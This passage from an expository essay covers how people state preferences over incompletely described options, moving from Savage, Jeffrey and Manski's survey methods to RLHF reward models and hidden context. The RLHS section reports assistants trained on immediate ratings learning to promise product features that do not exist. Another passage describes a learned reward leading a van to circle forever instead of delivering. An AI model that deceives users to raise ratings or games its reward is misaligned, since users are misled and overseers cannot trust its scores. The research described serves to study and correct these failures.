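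An observer who describes the prize only as "£1,000" will assume it is worth the same to Alice in both cases. From the values 1.2 and 0.6, he will infer that she thinks closure is twice as likely as survival, and so will put her probability of closure at two thirds when the true figure is 0.4. Further bets may not reveal the mistake. If every prize on offer is worth three times as much to her after a closure, her choices will be consistent and will fit the wrong probability exactly. Only a more detailed description, which distinguishes £1,000 with a wage from £1,000 without one, reveals the error.

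The same mistake would distort an observer's estimate of which life Alice prefers, because he needs her probabilities to calculate her utilities. Savage had a mathematical condition for a satisfactory small world, but checking it requires knowledge of the grand world. *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) reports that Savage found his own solution unsatisfactory because it seemed impossible to verify "without taking the grand world much too seriously".

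Gaifman and Liu identify another difficulty, in how Savage measures utilities. He assumes that for every consequence there is an act that would bring it about in every state, but many consequences are impossible in some states. A traveller cannot arrive by plane at the scheduled time if the airline has cancelled the flight, and Alice cannot spend her life in a working mine if the mine closes. Savage's method requires her to rank these impossible acts alongside real options. Gaifman and Liu prove that if the theory deals only with acts that have finitely many consequences, it needs just two acts with constant consequences, provided the person does not value them equally. This removes an absurdity from the theory, but Alice still needs preferences over a very large number of gambles.

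### Should people try to describe everything?

In Modica's model, people choose using the distinctions they are aware of and suspect that they have missed some, so he does not think that small decisions are copies of one grand decision. Alice might value a good life more than an act that appears to guarantee it, and a bad life less than an act that appears to guarantee it, because something she has not thought of could change the outcome. A number between 0 and 1 measures how far she trusts her own description. Suppose that number is 0.8, and that her doubts make no difference for a middling life worth 5. If the absorbing library life is worth 10 to her, an option that seems certain to lead to it is worth 5 + 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 9.

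This explains why it can make sense for Alice to love the life in the brochure and still hesitate to sign up for it, even if she cannot name anything the brochure leaves out. Savage's theory treats her hesitation as a mistake.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and argues that people construct small worlds, and the probabilities and preferences that go with them, while analysing a decision. On his view, a calculation of expected utility is an argument by analogy, which compares the person's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is quite good for Alice's bet with her friend. It is more doubtful for her choice of career, because a gambler knows the rules of the game, while Alice has to decide for herself what could happen and how likely it is.

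Expected utility makes coarse descriptions harmless in one respect. Suppose the dull library life, worth 2, turns out to cover two equally likely lives, a dull life among friends worth 3 and a dull and lonely life worth 1. Their average is 2, so replacing one line of the calculation with two leaves the value of the library unchanged. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, call this property partition invariance. Alice can therefore get the right answer without listing every life, as long as the number she attaches to each coarse outcome is the weighted average of the values of the more detailed outcomes inside it.

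Other theories of rational choice lack this property. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2, and a cautious person who weights each step up in value by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. The gamble is worth 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9 to her. If we combine the two worse outcomes into one and give it the value that Buchak's theory assigns to it, which is 1/4, the gamble is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9, even though the only change is that we have described it less finely.

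Buchak accepts that her theory therefore applies only to outcomes that include everything the person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the theory loses much of its appeal at this level of detail. It was meant to explain why people choose a guaranteed million dollars over a gamble that will probably pay at least as much but has a 1 percent chance of paying nothing. But someone who takes the million still faces uncertainty about the rest of their life. When Thoma and Weisberg replaced each outcome with a range of outcomes to reflect this uncertainty, the cautious person in Buchak's example preferred the gamble.

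So if Alice cares about risk in Buchak's way, it matters whether she thinks about careers or whole lives, and Russell's choice of whole lives needs a defence. One defence is that the things people value are found in whole lives. Edward McClennen, a philosopher whom Thoma and Weisberg quote, disagrees. He argues that a person evaluating a risk has to stop somewhere, and that she attaches value to the outcomes where she stops. If he is right, Alice may care about "librarian" as such.

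### Jeffrey's theory

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave up the separation between states, acts and consequences. In his theory, preferences are between propositions, meaning anything that can be true or false. The same ranking can therefore include both "Alice becomes a librarian" and "Alice becomes a librarian and the town closes the library when she is thirty".

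The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true. For Alice's two careers this gives the same sums as before, and a more detailed description again makes no difference as long as the averages are correct. Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, credits the theory with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds". In the £1,000 bet, for example, Jeffrey never has to treat the prize as worth the same whatever happens, because "Alice has £1,000 and a wage" and "Alice has £1,000 and no wage" are different propositions with different values.

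Jeffrey relied on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, whose assumptions are awkward for Russell. The theorem assumes that any proposition with some chance of being true can be divided into more specific ones without end, so there is no final level of complete lives from which all other values are built up. The value of "librarian" has to agree with the values of the more specific propositions under it, but neither is more basic.

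This shows that a theory of rational preference can be consistent without including preferences between whole lives, though Alice may still have them. Someone who believes that whole lives are the proper objects of preference therefore needs a reason from outside the mathematics. Russell's reason is that small options are vague, but in Jeffrey's theory a vague option can have a definite value.

The theory has drawbacks of its own. Preferences between propositions usually fit more than one combination of probabilities and values, so an observer still may not learn what Alice believes. The theory also treats a choice as evidence of what will happen, even when the choice does not cause it. Suppose timid people tend to become librarians and also tend to lead dull lives whatever job they take. If Alice chose the library, that would be evidence that she is timid and therefore that her life will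 be dull, which lowers the library's value in Jeffrey's theory. Many decision theorists object that she should count only what the choice would cause. They still average the values, but they replace Jeffrey's probabilities with the probabilities of what would happen if she chose the library.

### Preferences other things being equal

In Jeffrey's theory, Alice's preference for being a librarian over being a miner still rests on a kind of average. But people often state preferences between unspecified things without seeming to average anything. Someone who says she prefers dogs to cats has probably not estimated how likely she is to get any particular dog.

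It is also unclear what she means by preferring a dog to a cat, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she could own both. She may mean that she would rather have only a dog than only a cat, or that, if she already has a cat, she would rather add a dog than keep only the cat. Logicians commonly derive such preferences from a ranking of complete possible worlds, in which every detail is settled. The Encyclopedia calls this approach elegant but psychologically unrealistic, since nobody can think about anything as large as a whole world. It suggests using smaller alternatives that cover only the aspects the person is considering.

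The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed a different reading in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). On his reading, a person prefers one thing to another if they would rather have the first without the second than the second without the first, whatever their other circumstances, as long as those circumstances stay the same. If Alice prefers quiet to noise in this sense, then for any two jobs that differ only in how noisy they are, she prefers the quieter one. She can have this preference without assigning probabilities or imagining a complete life.

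Comparing options with "other things being equal" works well for quiet, because two jobs could differ only in noise. It works badly for "librarian" and "coal miner", because nobody can change Alice's job from one to the other and hold her pay, workmates, health and town fixed. The phrase also leaves open which things have to be equal. If they include her daily tasks, little difference between the two jobs remains.

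Computer scientists have turned von Wright's idea into a method for recording people's preferences. In *CP-nets* (2004), Craig Boutilier and colleagues describe conditional preference networks, which are diagrams that show which features of an option a person cares about and which of her preferences depend on other features. Each preference holds other things being equal.

Suppose Alice's options have two features, the job and the place, and she makes these statements:

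- Other things being equal, she prefers the library to the mine.
- If she works in a library, she prefers the city to a village.
- If she works in a mine, she prefers a village to the city.

Given what she said about librarians, she would rather work in a city library than a village library. She would rather work in a village library than a village mine, because only the job differs, and in a village mine than a city mine. These three comparisons rank all four combinations, from the city library at the top to the city mine at the bottom. Both library jobs rank above both mine jobs, so she can choose the library without knowing where either job would be or using any probabilities.

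If Alice instead prefers the city whatever her job, the city library still comes first, and the village mine now comes last. But the network does not rank the village library against the city mine, because they differ in both features and Alice has not said whether the job matters more to her than the place. She might have an answer if asked, but if she has none, assigning a utility to each combination would attribute to her a preference she does not have.

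A network is therefore much easier to fill in than a table of utilities, but we can answer fewer questions with it. We can't use it to weigh a small chance of a very good place against a large chance of a slightly better job. Even the ranking in the original example implied that the wrong place for a librarian is still better than the right place for a miner, which Alice never said. This followed from her words "other things being equal", and she might take them back once she noticed.

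### Do people want more than they say?

Delia Graff Fara, a philosopher of language, examined a similar gap in *Specifying Desires* (2013). She argues that a report of a desire can be true without giving the desire's exact content. In her example, Fiona wants to catch a fish that is edible and big enough for a meal. Catching a poisoned minnow would not satisfy this desire, even though Fiona would have caught a fish. Graff Fara concludes that the report "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is true but underspecifies what Fiona wants.

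This fits Russell's view in part. Alice may say that she wants to be a librarian when she actually wants to be one in a busy library, with time to read and enough money to live on. A machine that acted only on her words could get her a job she would hate. But Fiona's desire, though more specific than her words, is less specific than a preference for a whole life. It probably doesn't matter to her what colour the fish is or which bank of the river she catches it from, and nothing in the example suggests that she has ranked complete lives with fish in them.

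Another explanation is that Fiona just wants to catch a fish, because she expects an ordinary one, and most ordinary fish in that river would make a good supper. On the standard rule, a poisoned minnow is so unlikely a completion that it hardly affects the option's value, and Fiona is disappointed when she catches one. This explanation needs no hidden condition about size. The two explanations may still predict different behaviour. If Fiona learns that the river now contains only minnows, a defender of the standard rule will say that she no longer wants to catch a fish there, whereas Graff Fara can say that she has the same desire but now knows that the river cannot satisfy it.

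Those who think preferences between whole lives are more basic have to explain how Alice could have preferences over more lives than she could ever think about. They can reply that these preferences are dispositions, which do not require her to have thought about each case, but they then have to show that her dispositions cover the lives in question. They also have to explain why she answers questions about quiet and money so much more easily than questions about whole lives.

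Their opponents have to explain why preferences between incompletely specified things change so readily when people learn the details. Alice lost interest in the library when she heard about the overdue books. If she had simply preferred the library from the start, as a person might prefer blue to green, that news should not have mattered to her. They also have to explain how preferences about features combine. Alice may like quiet in a library full of colleagues and hate it when she works alone, so her attitude to quiet depends on much of the rest of her life. The more her attitudes to features depend on other things in this way, the less of her preference she can express one feature at a time.

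Her reaction to the news about overdue books is good evidence that her preference for the library depended on what she expected the job to be like. But a few expectations about the working day would have been enough to explain her reaction, so it isn't evidence that her preference depended on anything as large as a whole life.

### When a finer description changes the choice

All of these theories allow Alice's preference to change when she learns something new. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2010) models people whose choices change when someone describes the same possibilities in more detail, even though they learn nothing new.

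In the model, each possible event has a weight in the person's mind. The probability she acts on is the event's weight divided by the total weight of all the events in the description she is using. She then chooses by expected utility. Suppose "the mine stays open" has a weight of 3 for Alice and "the mine closes" has a weight of 2. She acts as if the mine will stay open with probability 3/5, or 0.6 as in the original example, so the mine is worth 4.8 to her. If the library is worth 4.4, as it was after she heard about the overdue books, she chooses the mine.

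The counsellor now lists three ways the mine could close: the coal could run out, the price could collapse, or a new law could forbid mining. Assume that these are the only ways, that they exclude one another, and that Alice already knew about them. Each has a weight of 1 when mentioned separately. The total weight is now 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the probability that the mine will stay open falls to 0.5. The mine is worth 4 to Alice, so she chooses the library.

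Listing the three causes of closure separately changes neither the facts nor her utilities for the four lives. Her choice changes because the causes have a total weight of 3 when listed separately, but a weight of 2 when "closes" stands for all of them. If the weights of the parts always added up to the weight of the whole, the extra detail would make no difference and the model would agree with the standard rule.

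Ahn and Ergin call an event transparent to a person if mentioning it separately doesn't change her choices. She completely overlooks an event if it has no influence on her choices until somebody mentions it. Alice might completely overlook a law against mining, even though she would acknowledge it if the counsellor brought it up.

Experimental evidence supports the assumption that people behave like this. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people mostly failed to allow for them and gave too little probability to the branch for all other problems.

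The more detailed description is closer to a description of whole lives, but it can still bias Alice's choice. The counsellor could have listed three reasons why the mine might survive and left "closes" as a single possibility. That description would have been just as detailed and might have sent her back to the mine. An even longer list might not correct the bias, because an event with many named versions could still get more weight than the evidence supports. An observer who sees only that Alice has switched careers cannot tell whether she has changed her mind about the two lives, received news about the mine, or heard the same possibilities from a more thorough counsellor.

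## What people assume when an option leaves things out

An observer who can't follow Alice through several lives may ask her which career she would choose. Researchers often study preferences this way, describing some options, asking people to pick one and analysing the answers as if they were real choices. But the options are incompletely specified, so the people answering have to assume something about whatever the descriptions omit.

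The economist Charles Manski calls such a description an incomplete scenario. In *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios* (1999), he points out that people answering the question have only part of the information they would have when actually choosing. Their answers therefore mix their preferences with their expectations about the missing facts. Manski's remedy is to ask for a probability instead of a single choice. Alice might say there is a 70 percent chance she would take the library job if she had both offers.

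Longer descriptions would not remove the problem. In a commentary on Manski's paper, Elke Weber (1999) points out that real decisions have so much context that any scenario a researcher describes will be incomplete.

### What a yes or a no can reveal

Manski's *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989) shows how little a yes or no reveals about what a person will do. In his model, her choice depends on *s*, what she knows when she answers, and *z*, everything relevant that happens between her answer and her choice. Given *s*, there is some probability *q* that she will do the thing she was asked about, and Manski assumes the best case, in which she knows *q*. If the researcher insists on a yes or no, she says yes when *q* is above one half.

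In a large group, between 50 and 100 percent of the people who say yes will do it, and between 0 and 50 percent of those who say no. If a fraction *p* of the group says yes, the fraction of the group that does it lies between *p*/2 and (1 + *p*)/2. For example, if 40 percent of school leavers say they would take a library job, between 20 and 70 percent of all the school leavers will take one. The range is 50 percentage points wide for any *p*.

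What people say they will do can differ greatly from what they do, even if nobody makes a mistake. If each person has a 51 percent chance of taking a job, they will all say yes when asked whether they will take it, but only about half will. Manski applies this to a survey of American women in which 40.5 percent intended in 1970 to have more children and 34 percent had them in the next five years. The women may have forecast accurately, although the demographers who ran the study looked for an error in their forecasts. If the researchers had asked for probabilities, the average answer would have directly predicted the share of women who had more children.

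Real people do not always match this best case. Manski compared what American high-school graduates expected in autumn 1973 with what they were doing a year later. Among the men, 80 percent of those who expected to be working were working, compared with 42 percent of those who did not expect to be. Both figures fall within the bounds. But only about 16 percent of the graduates who expected to be taking vocational courses were taking them, while the model requires at least half.

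A single event that affects everybody could produce such a result. If the local mine closes, all the students who reasonably expected to become miners will be wrong at the same time. Manski could not think of an obvious event of that kind between 1973 and 1974, and he declined to guess at other explanations. A probability is therefore more informative than a yes-or-no answer only if people can estimate their own behaviour fairly well.

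### Expecting to choose and choosing now

The wording of the question also matters. A researcher can ask Alice which career she expects to choose, or which she would choose if she had to sign a contract today. Manski shows that a perfectly rational person may give different answers to the two questions.

In the first version of Alice's choice, the library was worth 6 to her. The mine was worth 8 if it stayed open and 0 if it closed, and it had a 60 percent chance of staying open. Suppose she will find out whether the mine is staying open before she has to choose, but will learn nothing more about the library. She has a 60 percent chance of learning that the mine is staying open and choosing it, so she expects to choose the mine. If she has to sign today, the mine is worth only 4.8 to her on average, so she signs for the library.

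Alice has the same utilities and beliefs throughout, though an observer who heard both answers might conclude that she had changed her mind or had no settled preference. Her first answer favors the mine because it will probably turn out better than the library, while her second favors the library because the mine is worse on average. The mine is only 2 better than the library if it stays open, but 6 worse if it closes.

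Asking for a probability does not remove this difference. Alice would answer Manski's question with a 60 percent chance of choosing the mine, because Manski wants to predict what she will do once she knows more. Someone deciding on her behalf today needs to know which option she prefers now.

### From percentages to preferences

Researchers can still infer preferences from stated probabilities if they vary the options. Blass, Lach and Manski (2010), in *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, did this for the reliability of household electricity in Israel. A random utility model divides an option's value into a part that depends on the described features and a part that depends on everything else. The respondent does not yet know the second part, so she gives a percentage.

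Let *q* be the stated chance that a household would choose the first of two electricity supplies. If the unknown part follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, the difference in value between the two descriptions is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A chance of 50 percent means no difference, 73 percent means a difference of about 1, and 88 percent means a difference of about 2.

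Suppose a household says there is a 73 percent chance it would choose the more reliable supply if both cost the same, and a 50 percent chance if the reliable one cost ten shekels more a month. The extra reliability is therefore worth ten shekels a month to the household, even though it never said with certainty which supply it would choose.

People often give round answers of 0 or 100 percent, which make the logarithm infinite. Blass and his co-authors therefore recommend fitting the model to the median answer rather than the mean, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the extreme answers are.

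Wiswall and Zafar (2016), in *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, asked a question much closer to Alice's. In May 2012 they surveyed undergraduates at New York University about hypothetical jobs. Each question described three jobs by features such as salary, expected pay rises, the risk of dismissal and whether part-time work was possible. The students had to imagine that they were thirty, that they had been offered all three jobs and that the jobs were otherwise identical. They gave the percentage chance that they would take each one.

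From the answers, Wiswall and Zafar calculated how much salary the students would give up for each feature:

| Feature | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Option of working part-time | 7.3% | 1% |
| Risk of dismissal one percentage point lower | 4% | 0.6% |
| Annual pay growth one percentage point higher | 0.6% | 3.4% |

Women's valuation of pay growth, 0.6 percent, was too small to distinguish from zero. Students of the same sex also differed a good deal from one another.

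These figures would be harder to get from real careers. If women work part-time more often than men, that may be because they want to, because employers offer them different jobs, or because part-time jobs have some other feature they like. In a hypothetical choice, the researcher controls the offers. About four years later, Wiswall and Zafar contacted some of the students again and found that those who had valued flexible hours highly were more likely to have jobs that offered them. This is encouraging, though the students' actual jobs also depended on who would hire them.

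Later experiments gave partly different results. *Salary, flexibility or career opportunity?* reports that in two of them women found part-time and full-time work equally attractive, and contrasts this with Wiswall and Zafar's result, which it describes as women giving up salary to work part-time. But Wiswall and Zafar put a price on having the option to work part-time, so the alternatives in their study left different things unspecified from those in the later experiments. A woman could pay for that option in case she has children or falls ill, and still want to work full-time for now.

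The instruction that the jobs are otherwise identical doesn't specify what their shared features are. If a student would value flexible hours only in a city with long commutes, her answer depends on the city she happens to imagine. She may also find the instruction hard to follow, because in her experience employers who offer flexible hours differ from other employers in many ways.

### Facts that people infer from other facts

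Political scientists have measured how often people draw such inferences. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied surveys that describe an imaginary situation and change one detail to see how it affects people's opinions. The method works only if changing the detail doesn't change people's beliefs about everything else, a condition they call information equivalence. They found evidence that researchers were aware of this problem in only 14 percent of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed.

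In July 2015, researchers asked 3,080 Americans to read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked whether the United States should attack it and what the country had been like ten years earlier. For the earlier period, they chose questions whose answers the word "democracy" should not have affected, such as whether the country was mostly Christian, whether it had large oil reserves and how much it traded with the United States.

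The word "democracy" affected the answers to every one of these questions. People who read about a democracy imagined a richer, whiter and more Christian country, with less oil and closer ties to America. Their guesses were sensible, since real democracies tend to be like that. But if people then opposed an attack, the researchers could not tell whether they were reluctant to attack a democracy or a country they pictured as somewhere in Europe.

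To reduce these inferences, Dafoe and colleagues told some readers to think about the situation in general, not about a particular country in the news. This made no difference. They gave other readers more details about the country's trade, alliances and military strength, which reduced inferences about those matters and closely related ones but seldom eliminated them. These readers still guessed about religion, race and oil.

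The third remedy, which worked best, was to describe a chance event that decided whether the country was a democracy. A gunman shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other the president survived and so did the democracy. Since the path of a bullet has nothing to do with a country's religion or oil, readers had little reason to draw conclusions about either. The better design did not reverse the main finding here, because readers were less willing to attack a democracy under every design.

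A second study is close to Alice's case. Audrey Latura asked whether people would be more willing to accept a demanding promotion if their firm subsidized childcare. People who read that it did also formed a different opinion of the firm in other ways. In another version, everyone read that the firm gave out free childcare places by lottery, and only the result varied. The unwanted inferences shrank but did not disappear. Dafoe and colleagues suggest one reason. The description did not give the odds, so winners may have assumed that the firm had many places, and losers that the lottery was a publicity stunt.

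None of these remedies fully solves the problem. Adding details can even make it worse. If the description places the nuclear country in the Middle East, readers can infer more about its religion from the word "democracy", because democracy and religion are more closely correlated there than in the world as a whole. Too many details can also make the country implausible. A story about an assassination shows what people think about fragile democracies, which may differ from what they think about stable ones like Belgium.

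This affects Manski's method too. Alice can use a percentage to express doubt about what the description omits, but the percentage does not separate her liking for a feature from her liking for whatever she infers from it. Suppose flexible hours add 0.4 to the value of a job for her, and the considerate boss she expects to come with them adds 0.6. Her percentages will imply a value of 1 for flexible hours. That figure may predict her choices well as long as flexible jobs have considerate bosses. But if a machine found her a job with flexible hours and an inconsiderate boss, she would get less than half the value it had calculated.

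Whether Alice's inferences cause a problem depends on what the observer wants to know. He needs her answer with all its assumptions to predict whether she will apply for jobs described as "librarian", because she will make the same assumptions when she reads the advertisement. But to learn which life she prefers, he has to find out what she was assuming.

### Learning from pairs of outputs

Developers of AI systems now collect a great many comparisons of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two of a system's outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and mark the one they prefer. A program called a reward model learns to give preferred outputs higher scores, and the developers then train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

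Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two outputs, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, as in the calculation for electricity. The Israeli household stated its own uncertainty, but the people who compare outputs only pick one, so the learner has to estimate the percentage from how often different people pick A. If A wins 73 percent of the time, the formula treats the result the same way whether the judges were unsure, made mistakes, or had different tastes, with 73 percent having one taste and 27 percent another.

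In an influential early experiment in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and video games. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. People could also mark two clips as equally good, which counted as an even split, or as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The reward model trained on these comparisons therefore gave a definite ranking even to clips that a person had declined to rank.

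Christiano and his colleagues scored a clip by adding up the rewards for each moment in it. A clip is an incompletely specified option, because it ends before the consequences of what it shows. Bradley Knox and colleagues questioned this scoring in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022). They proposed that people look beyond the end of the clip and judge how good the decisions in it were.

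Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move and gains 50 when it arrives. Two clips begin with the van five moves from its destination. In one, it makes three moves towards the destination, and in the other, it makes three moves away. The rewards in each clip total −3, so a learner that adds up rewards will predict that half of viewers prefer each clip.

Regret, in Knox's sense, is how many points the decisions in a clip lose compared with the best decisions available. From the starting point, the van could have scored 50 − 5 = 45. After three moves in the right direction, it can still score −3 + 48 = 45, so the regret is 0. After three moves in the wrong direction, it can score at most −3 + 42 = 39, so the regret is 6. A viewer who judges by regret will prefer the first clip, as almost anyone would.

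Knox and his colleagues tested the two models with a delivery game on a grid. They taught people how the game awarded points, then asked them to compare pairs of short clips. Since the researchers had set the points, they could calculate both the reward and the regret in each clip. Regret predicted people's choices better than reward did, and a learner that assumed people choose by regret played the game better than one that assumed they choose by reward.

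The result shows that people judged the clips partly by what would come next, but not that they calculate regret in their heads. It also comes from a simple game in which everyone had learned the same scoring. The regret model assumes that the van will drive perfectly after the clip ends, much as Russell assumes that Alice will act as well as possible in every future. A viewer who expected the driver to get lost again would judge the clip differently.

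A later paper by Knox and others, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes that people add up rewards. The numbers it learns as rewards are then actually estimates of how much worse each move is than the best move in the same position, with the best move at 0.

A machine that always makes the highest-scoring move can use these numbers safely. But if it treats them as rewards and plans a route to collect the highest total, small errors in the estimates may make some circuit of streets add up to slightly more than 0. The highest-scoring route is then to drive the van round that circuit forever and never deliver the parcel.

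The two models don't differ when people compare two complete answers to the same question and nothing follows, but they do when an answer is one step in a long conversation or task, because the person judging that step has to imagine the rest.

### Changing the judges, or showing them more

Two papers from 2025 try to improve the comparisons people make. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people judge the way the learner assumes they do, without changing the learner. They showed some people the relevant totals for each clip, trained others to judge by reward or by regret, and reworded the question for a third group. Each method moved people's answers towards the preference model the researchers had chosen.

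Hatgis-Kessell and his colleagues say they want to change only how people apply their preferences, not the preferences themselves. In a game with known points, a researcher can check whether trained judges give more accurate answers. Nobody has a list of points for Alice's life, so a researcher couldn't check whether training had made her answers more accurate or only more uniform.

*RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, examines feedback that people give before they know the consequences of a choice. Someone who rates a shopping assistant right after talking to it has to guess whether she will like what she bought, and the assistant's claims influence her guess. Training on such ratings can therefore encourage an assistant to promise features that a product doesn't have. The researchers found that satisfaction ratings could rise during training while customers did worse.

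To fix this, they simulated what happened next and showed it to the evaluators before asking for a rating. An evaluator might learn, for example, that the television had arrived without the feature she wanted. Assistants trained on these later ratings served users better, both in simulations and when people tested them. An evaluator can learn most of what she needs to know about a television from one further scene, but a career has many more consequences, and showing whether career advice had turned out well would take a much longer simulation.

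### Hidden context

Judges may also disagree because they want different things or have different situations in mind. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the learner's data. This includes the judge's tastes, the instructions she was given and her assumptions about whatever the options leave out.

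Suppose 60 percent of judges value output A at 1 and output B at 0, and the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 10. If each judge picks the output she values more, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. But the average value of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and that of B is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

More comparisons would not correct this. If the minority valued B at 1 instead of 10, A would have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.4, but every judge would still make the same choices. So no method that uses only these choices can determine which output is better on average.

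The result depends on judges never making mistakes. Suppose each judge errs as often as the Bradley-Terry formula implies for her own values. Members of the majority, for whom the outputs differ in value by only 1, pick A 73 percent of the time, and the minority almost never does. A therefore wins about 0.6 × 0.73 = 44 percent of the comparisons, and the learner ranks B first. The learner can detect how strongly people feel only because they make more mistakes when they care less, so training judges to be more consistent would remove that information.

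Siththaranjan and his colleagues proved that when people compare every pair of options equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against each of the others. The ranking of A and B can therefore depend on which other options are included.

Now we add an output C, which the majority likes least and the minority ranks between B and A. Everyone again picks reliably. A still beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so it averages 60 percent. B gets 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, so it averages 70 percent. The learner now ranks B above A, although no judge has changed her mind about either.

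Whether B should rank first depends on what the percentages represent. If they represent groups of people, taking the average assumes that a gain of 10 for one person matters ten times as much as a gain of 1 for another, which we can't establish from people's choices. But hidden context can also vary within one person. Suppose Alice compares a library job with a mining job on many days. On 60 percent of them she pictures the mine closing and slightly prefers the library job, and on the other 40 percent she pictures it staying open and much prefers the mining job. If those percentages match the real chances of the mine closing or staying open, the expected utility rule favors the mining job, but a learner that counts her answers would recommend the library job.

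As a remedy, Siththaranjan and his colleagues had the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden may be affecting the judgments. They tested this on comparisons in which some judges had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, with no record of which standard each judge had used. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture sometimes preferred an answer that complied with a dangerous request. Choosing answers by the low end of their ranges made this less common. That is a cautious policy for a chatbot, but it would steer Alice away from any career that some people love and others hate.

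### Recording who judged, and what they assumed

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, makes the problem more precise. It assumes that each user follows her own Bradley-Terry formula, with a number β that measures how reliably she picks the answer she values more. It then calculates the worst-case ratio between the highest average value users could have received and the average value a training method gives them. For standard RLHF this ratio is at least about β, and it can be far higher when developers also keep the system close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. For another method, which looks for a system whose answers win at least half their comparisons against those of any other system, the ratio is about β/2. On ordinary data, the ratios may be much lower.

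*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Ali Shirali and colleagues, considers a single system that serves several types of user. To aim for the highest average reward across the types, a developer needs some information about who made each comparison, and even a little helps. Developers who store only the winning answers lose this information.

*Diverging Preferences*, by Michael Zhang and colleagues, sorts disagreements between judges in existing collections of comparisons into ten categories. Most arose because the request was underspecified or because people liked different styles of answer. Reward models usually treat such disagreements as random error.

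The best answer to a question such as how antibiotics work depends on whether a doctor or a child is asking. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Chaitanya Malaviya and colleagues took requests that left out such details, wrote follow-up questions about the user with possible answers, and showed these to evaluators along with the original requests. The extra context sometimes reversed the ranking of two AI models, and evaluators relied less on superficial qualities such as style.

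This is the same remedy as adding details about the nuclear country, and it probably has the same weakness. An evaluator who learns that the user is a child no longer has to guess her age, but may now guess that she has a short attention span and so prefer the briefer answer.

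## Whether comparing whole lives would settle what a person prefers

People who compare short descriptions have to guess what the descriptions leave out. Russell's film test would end the guessing, because each film would show Alice everything she cares about in one possible life. But her answer could depend on choices about how the films are made and how she watches them.

### Running the test

A film of Alice's next fifty years would last fifty years at normal speed, so Russell imagines that she experiences each life "in a compressed form". An editor could compress the mining life by keeping its most memorable scenes, such as a rescue underground and the party that followed. Or he could pick one waking hour in every thousand at random. Fifty years contain about 292,000 waking hours, so this version would last 292 hours and consist mostly of drilling, driving and washing up. The rescue,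 which took one afternoon, probably wouldn't appear. Both films are accurate, yet Alice could easily prefer the mine after seeing the first and the library after the second.

The editor also has to decide how much of the miner's mind Alice shares. Suppose that after ten years underground the miner in the film is proud of her work and looks down on people with desk jobs. If Alice feels this pride as her own, she absorbs a judgment about mining along with the facts. If she sees only a tired woman covered in dust, she has to form her own reaction, and she may miss much of what makes that life worth living.

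Russell wants the answer to come from Alice as she is now, but she will have gone through two lifetimes of virtual experience before she gives it, and even a year abroad can change some people. An experimenter could stipulate that the films update Alice's preferences without changing them, but updating is as hard to distinguish from changing when she watches a film as when she spends years working in a library.

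Memory also complicates the comparison. If Alice remembers the library film during the mining film, she experiences the mine as someone who has already had a long, quiet life, which no real miner has. The noise may appal her by contrast, or it may come as a relief. If the experimenter blocks her memory of the first film, mining will feel more as it does to a miner, but he then has to restore the memory so that she can compare the two. He could instead show the films to two copies of Alice in opposite orders, but if the copies disagreed, he would not know which one to believe.

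He also has to choose when to ask. If Alice answers as the mining film ends, its last scene may strongly influence her answer. After a month she will have calmed down and thought about it, but she will have forgotten many of the details, and her sister may have persuaded her to change her mind.

The discussion so far concerns a single pair of lives. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a blog post by a reader of Russell's book, objects that a person has too many possible lives for her, and probably for any computer, to compare in full. Somebody would have to narrow them down by describing them more abstractly, and it is unclear where to start.

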